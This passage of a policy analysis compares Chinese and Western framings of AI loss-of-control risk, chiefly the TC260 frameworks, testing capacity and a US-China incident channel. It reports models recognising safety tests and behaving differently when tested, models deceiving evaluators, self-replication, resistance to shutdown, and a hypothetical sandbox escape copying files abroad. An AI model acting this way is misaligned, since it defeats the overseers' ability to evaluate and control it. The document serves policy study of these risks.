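Version 3.0 is the best evidence that the shared threat model has reached officials. Besides the box on unexpected behaviour, it has a second box on cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. In that box, TC260 explains that agents now have access to networks, programs and files, and that if behavioural limits, sandboxing and live monitoring are all too weak, abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real operations. A safety engineer at OpenAI or Google would recognise this account of how the harm comes about, which has no counterpart in Version 1.0.

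### Evidence that the label is borrowed

Chinese regulators measure other risks much more closely than loss of control. Zhang and colleagues describe a national standard of April 2025 that turns the Interim Measures for generative AI into detailed tests with numerical thresholds. It covers 31 risks, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service. Version 3.0's item on model behaviour sets no threshold for deception, resource acquisition or refusal to shut down. These are harder to test for than forbidden content, but Chinese standards writers clearly know how to set thresholds, so the gap probably reflects their priorities as well as the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues, who favour the convergence argument, concede that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophic risk.

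China's capacity to test is also limited. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that defences for AI safety were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was becoming harder. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind America's. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication, but the company has not published the results. The tests suggest that at least one leading developer takes the danger seriously, but outsiders cannot use them to check anything.

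A government can include loss of control in a long list of risks without giving up anything, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the government prioritizes it. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of TC260's framework and asked how the Communist Party would rank them. They expected control of political content to remain the top priority. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), though it also makes preventing risk the starting point and aim of governance. Its broad group of inherent risks includes both models that deceive their evaluators and other countries' export controls.

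Translation can make a weak duty look stronger. The Tsinghua CISS glossary summarises a measure from version 2.0 in Chinese and English. The Chinese summary describes developers regularly testing whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control, but the English adds that they "will be required" to do so.

The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports an argument by Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing turned its attention this year from what AI says to what it does. The May guidelines on agents fit that description, but a duty to be able to interrupt an agent does not include a duty to find out whether it would resist.

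Version 1.0 used the shared wording with almost no threat model behind it. Version 3.0 has a partial threat model but still no tests or duties of its own. Calling the wording merely borrowed is therefore too harsh for Version 3.0, but roughly accurate for the binding rules, where the subject barely appears.

### The same test applied to Western texts

Much of this criticism would also apply to the Californian and EU texts, which let each company set its own thresholds for loss of control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, mixes sample wording with placeholders and leaves much of the substance for the company to supply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer have a threshold for self-replication.

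Western specialists make similar complaints. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises two regulations for lacking an operationally complete definition, and offers one for AI used inside companies. Under its definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure or evaluations in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is useful because shutting a system down after the damage is done is not much help, a point that none of the four texts in the table makes.

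Plans for responding to a loss of control are underdeveloped everywhere. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds a great deal of work on preventing loss of control and very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It lists developing clear red lines that evaluators could apply in practice as future research, which implies that nobody has them yet.

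The Chinese and Western frameworks differ mainly in enforcement, because officials in Europe and California can penalise a company and TC260 cannot. It would be unfair to treat missing measurements as proof of insincerity in China but as a sign of immature science in California.

### Where the wording came from

TC260 released version 1.0 three months before Fudan's first paper, so its drafters must have got the idea of self-replication from somewhere else. By mid-2024 they could have read about METR's tests, the IDAIS red lines, the *Science* article and recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law that summer.

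The content fits direct copying less well than the dates do. Someone working from the IDAIS statement would probably have kept its red line on deception, which version 1.0 leaves out. Version 1.0 instead includes self-awareness, which appears in neither METR's definition nor the IDAIS red lines and reads more like an older, popular idea of machine rebellion. TC260 kept it in version 2.0, where the item's heading, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, begins with the awakening of AI "self-awareness". The drafters most likely drew on a general stock of ideas about dangerous AI, some from recent research and some much older.

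The dangers in the current text resemble findings from international research, but the remedies have a clearer source in the Chinese leadership's own vocabulary for handling emergencies. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", in the translation that Zhang and colleagues quote. Version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control lists the same three measures in the same order (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), with laws and regulations added before them.

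Where a term came from is a poor guide to whether the people now using it mean it. Fudan, for example, openly borrowed METR's test category and then ran experiments with it.

### Human control as a political phrase

Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. Both adjectives match names of risk categories in TC260's framework. Thorbecke writes that Xi repeated the point about human control to Donald Trump.

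The phrase commits him to very little, since no government argues for the opposite. It may also mean more than one thing. Sheehan and Singer include among the Party's fears the risk that AI "could escape human—and therefore the party's—control". A leader with that worry has good reason to fear a runaway model, a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions, and a foreign company whose software he cannot inspect.

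China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed the last kind of concern in September, when he wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* recommends reading Chen's article closely and argues that runaway AI development does not serve China's interests. That seems right, but an American model that attacks Chinese networks is a problem for Beijing whether or not its operators have lost control of it.

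China has rejected calls to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. According to The News International, Amodei also wanted to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible and still supported export controls on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American firms.

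This refusal is weak evidence about what Chinese officials believe, because a government could fully accept the danger and still reject a plan that its author says should keep that government behind. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" the same month, and nobody takes this as evidence that American laboratories do not share the threat model. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's concerns and the Chinese government's, citing version 3.0's treatment of agents and recursive self-improvement.

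Huawei's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". On this view, loss of control is a real risk of frontier AI, but China has not yet reached the frontier. The view also suits Huawei's commercial interests, since the company sells AI chips.

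Tests published three months before Xu spoke cast doubt on his claim about the early risks, though he may be right about the severe ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise an evaluation to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario in front of it was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research, which produced the findings, saw the same ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Recognising a test is far short of escaping one, but it is one of the EU Code's eight sources of loss of control, and version 3.0's box includes a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

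### The US-China incident channel

Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced one practical result, a "channel" for reporting AI-related incidents. Thorbecke is sceptical of it. During the spy-balloon crisis of 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call. Such a channel also works only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke would prefer ways for companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

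The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and their different vocabularies could make that harder. Suppose an unreleased Chinese model breaks out of its sandbox in Hangzhou, copies some files to a server in Oregon and is back under control within an hour. An official thinking in terms of SB 53 would see no casualties and nothing to report. One who has read version 3.0 would recognise a listed behaviour, but might regard it as a domestic matter that the company had already fixed. If a delivery robot in Shenzhen ran into a crowd, a Chinese official could naturally call that shikong, and an American counterpart would wonder why it had been reported through this channel.

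The two sides could avoid the problem by agreeing to report observable events, such as any unauthorised transfer of a model's weights across a border or any intrusion by an agent into a system in the other country, whatever each side calls them. China has a modest domestic parallel. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance has proposed that industry bodies pass incident notices to users and security firms, 央广网 reports.

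Leia Wang warns that neither the Chinese nor the US government looks ready for a loss of control. Su thinks China's central authority over infrastructure and business might let it respond faster than the United States could. But that advantage depends on officials hearing about the event, and a company with no duty to report it has a reason to keep quiet.

### Rival readings and what they predict

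If Chinese officials fear the same events as Western specialists and their rules are merely behind, the rules should catch up soon. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. A Chinese standard on agents would then test for deception, copying and resistance to shutdown, with pass marks like those for content, and would apply inside laboratories before release. DeepSeek and its competitors would begin to publish their results, and officials would use the incident channel even when the escaped model was Chinese. So far the evidence for this reading is mostly in documents, above all the change between versions 1.0 and 3.0.

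If the shared wording is mainly diplomatic, loss of control would appear in English translations, summit statements and UN speeches, but fade from the work of inspectors and standards committees. The wording would change from year to year with international fashion, and China would raise American incidents through the channel but say little about its own. The lack of tests fits this reading, but the guidelines on agents do not, because they address Chinese developers and offer foreign readers little.

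Officials may instead fear disorder in general, with a rebellious AI as only one possible cause. Channel NewsAsia reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses a "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the worst case in AI. Weng recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy, all familiar from other hazardous industries. Operators can lose control of a reactor, which has no goals of its own, through bad design, bad procedure and slowness to admit the facts. On this reading, China will produce emergency plans, stop buttons and strict rules for agents that the public uses, but will show much less interest in whether an unreleased model would deceive its testers. This reading fits the existing binding rules and guidelines better than the other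 two, though it does not explain why TC260 described models that hide their abilities.

Xu's remark also suggests that Chinese officials and developers may accept the Western threat model but regard it as a problem for later. If so, strict duties would follow the first serious escape by a Chinese model rather than the next round of research. This differs from the catching-up reading mainly in when the duties would arrive. California is a partial precedent, since Newsom issued his executive order on AI safety only after the break-in at Hugging Face.
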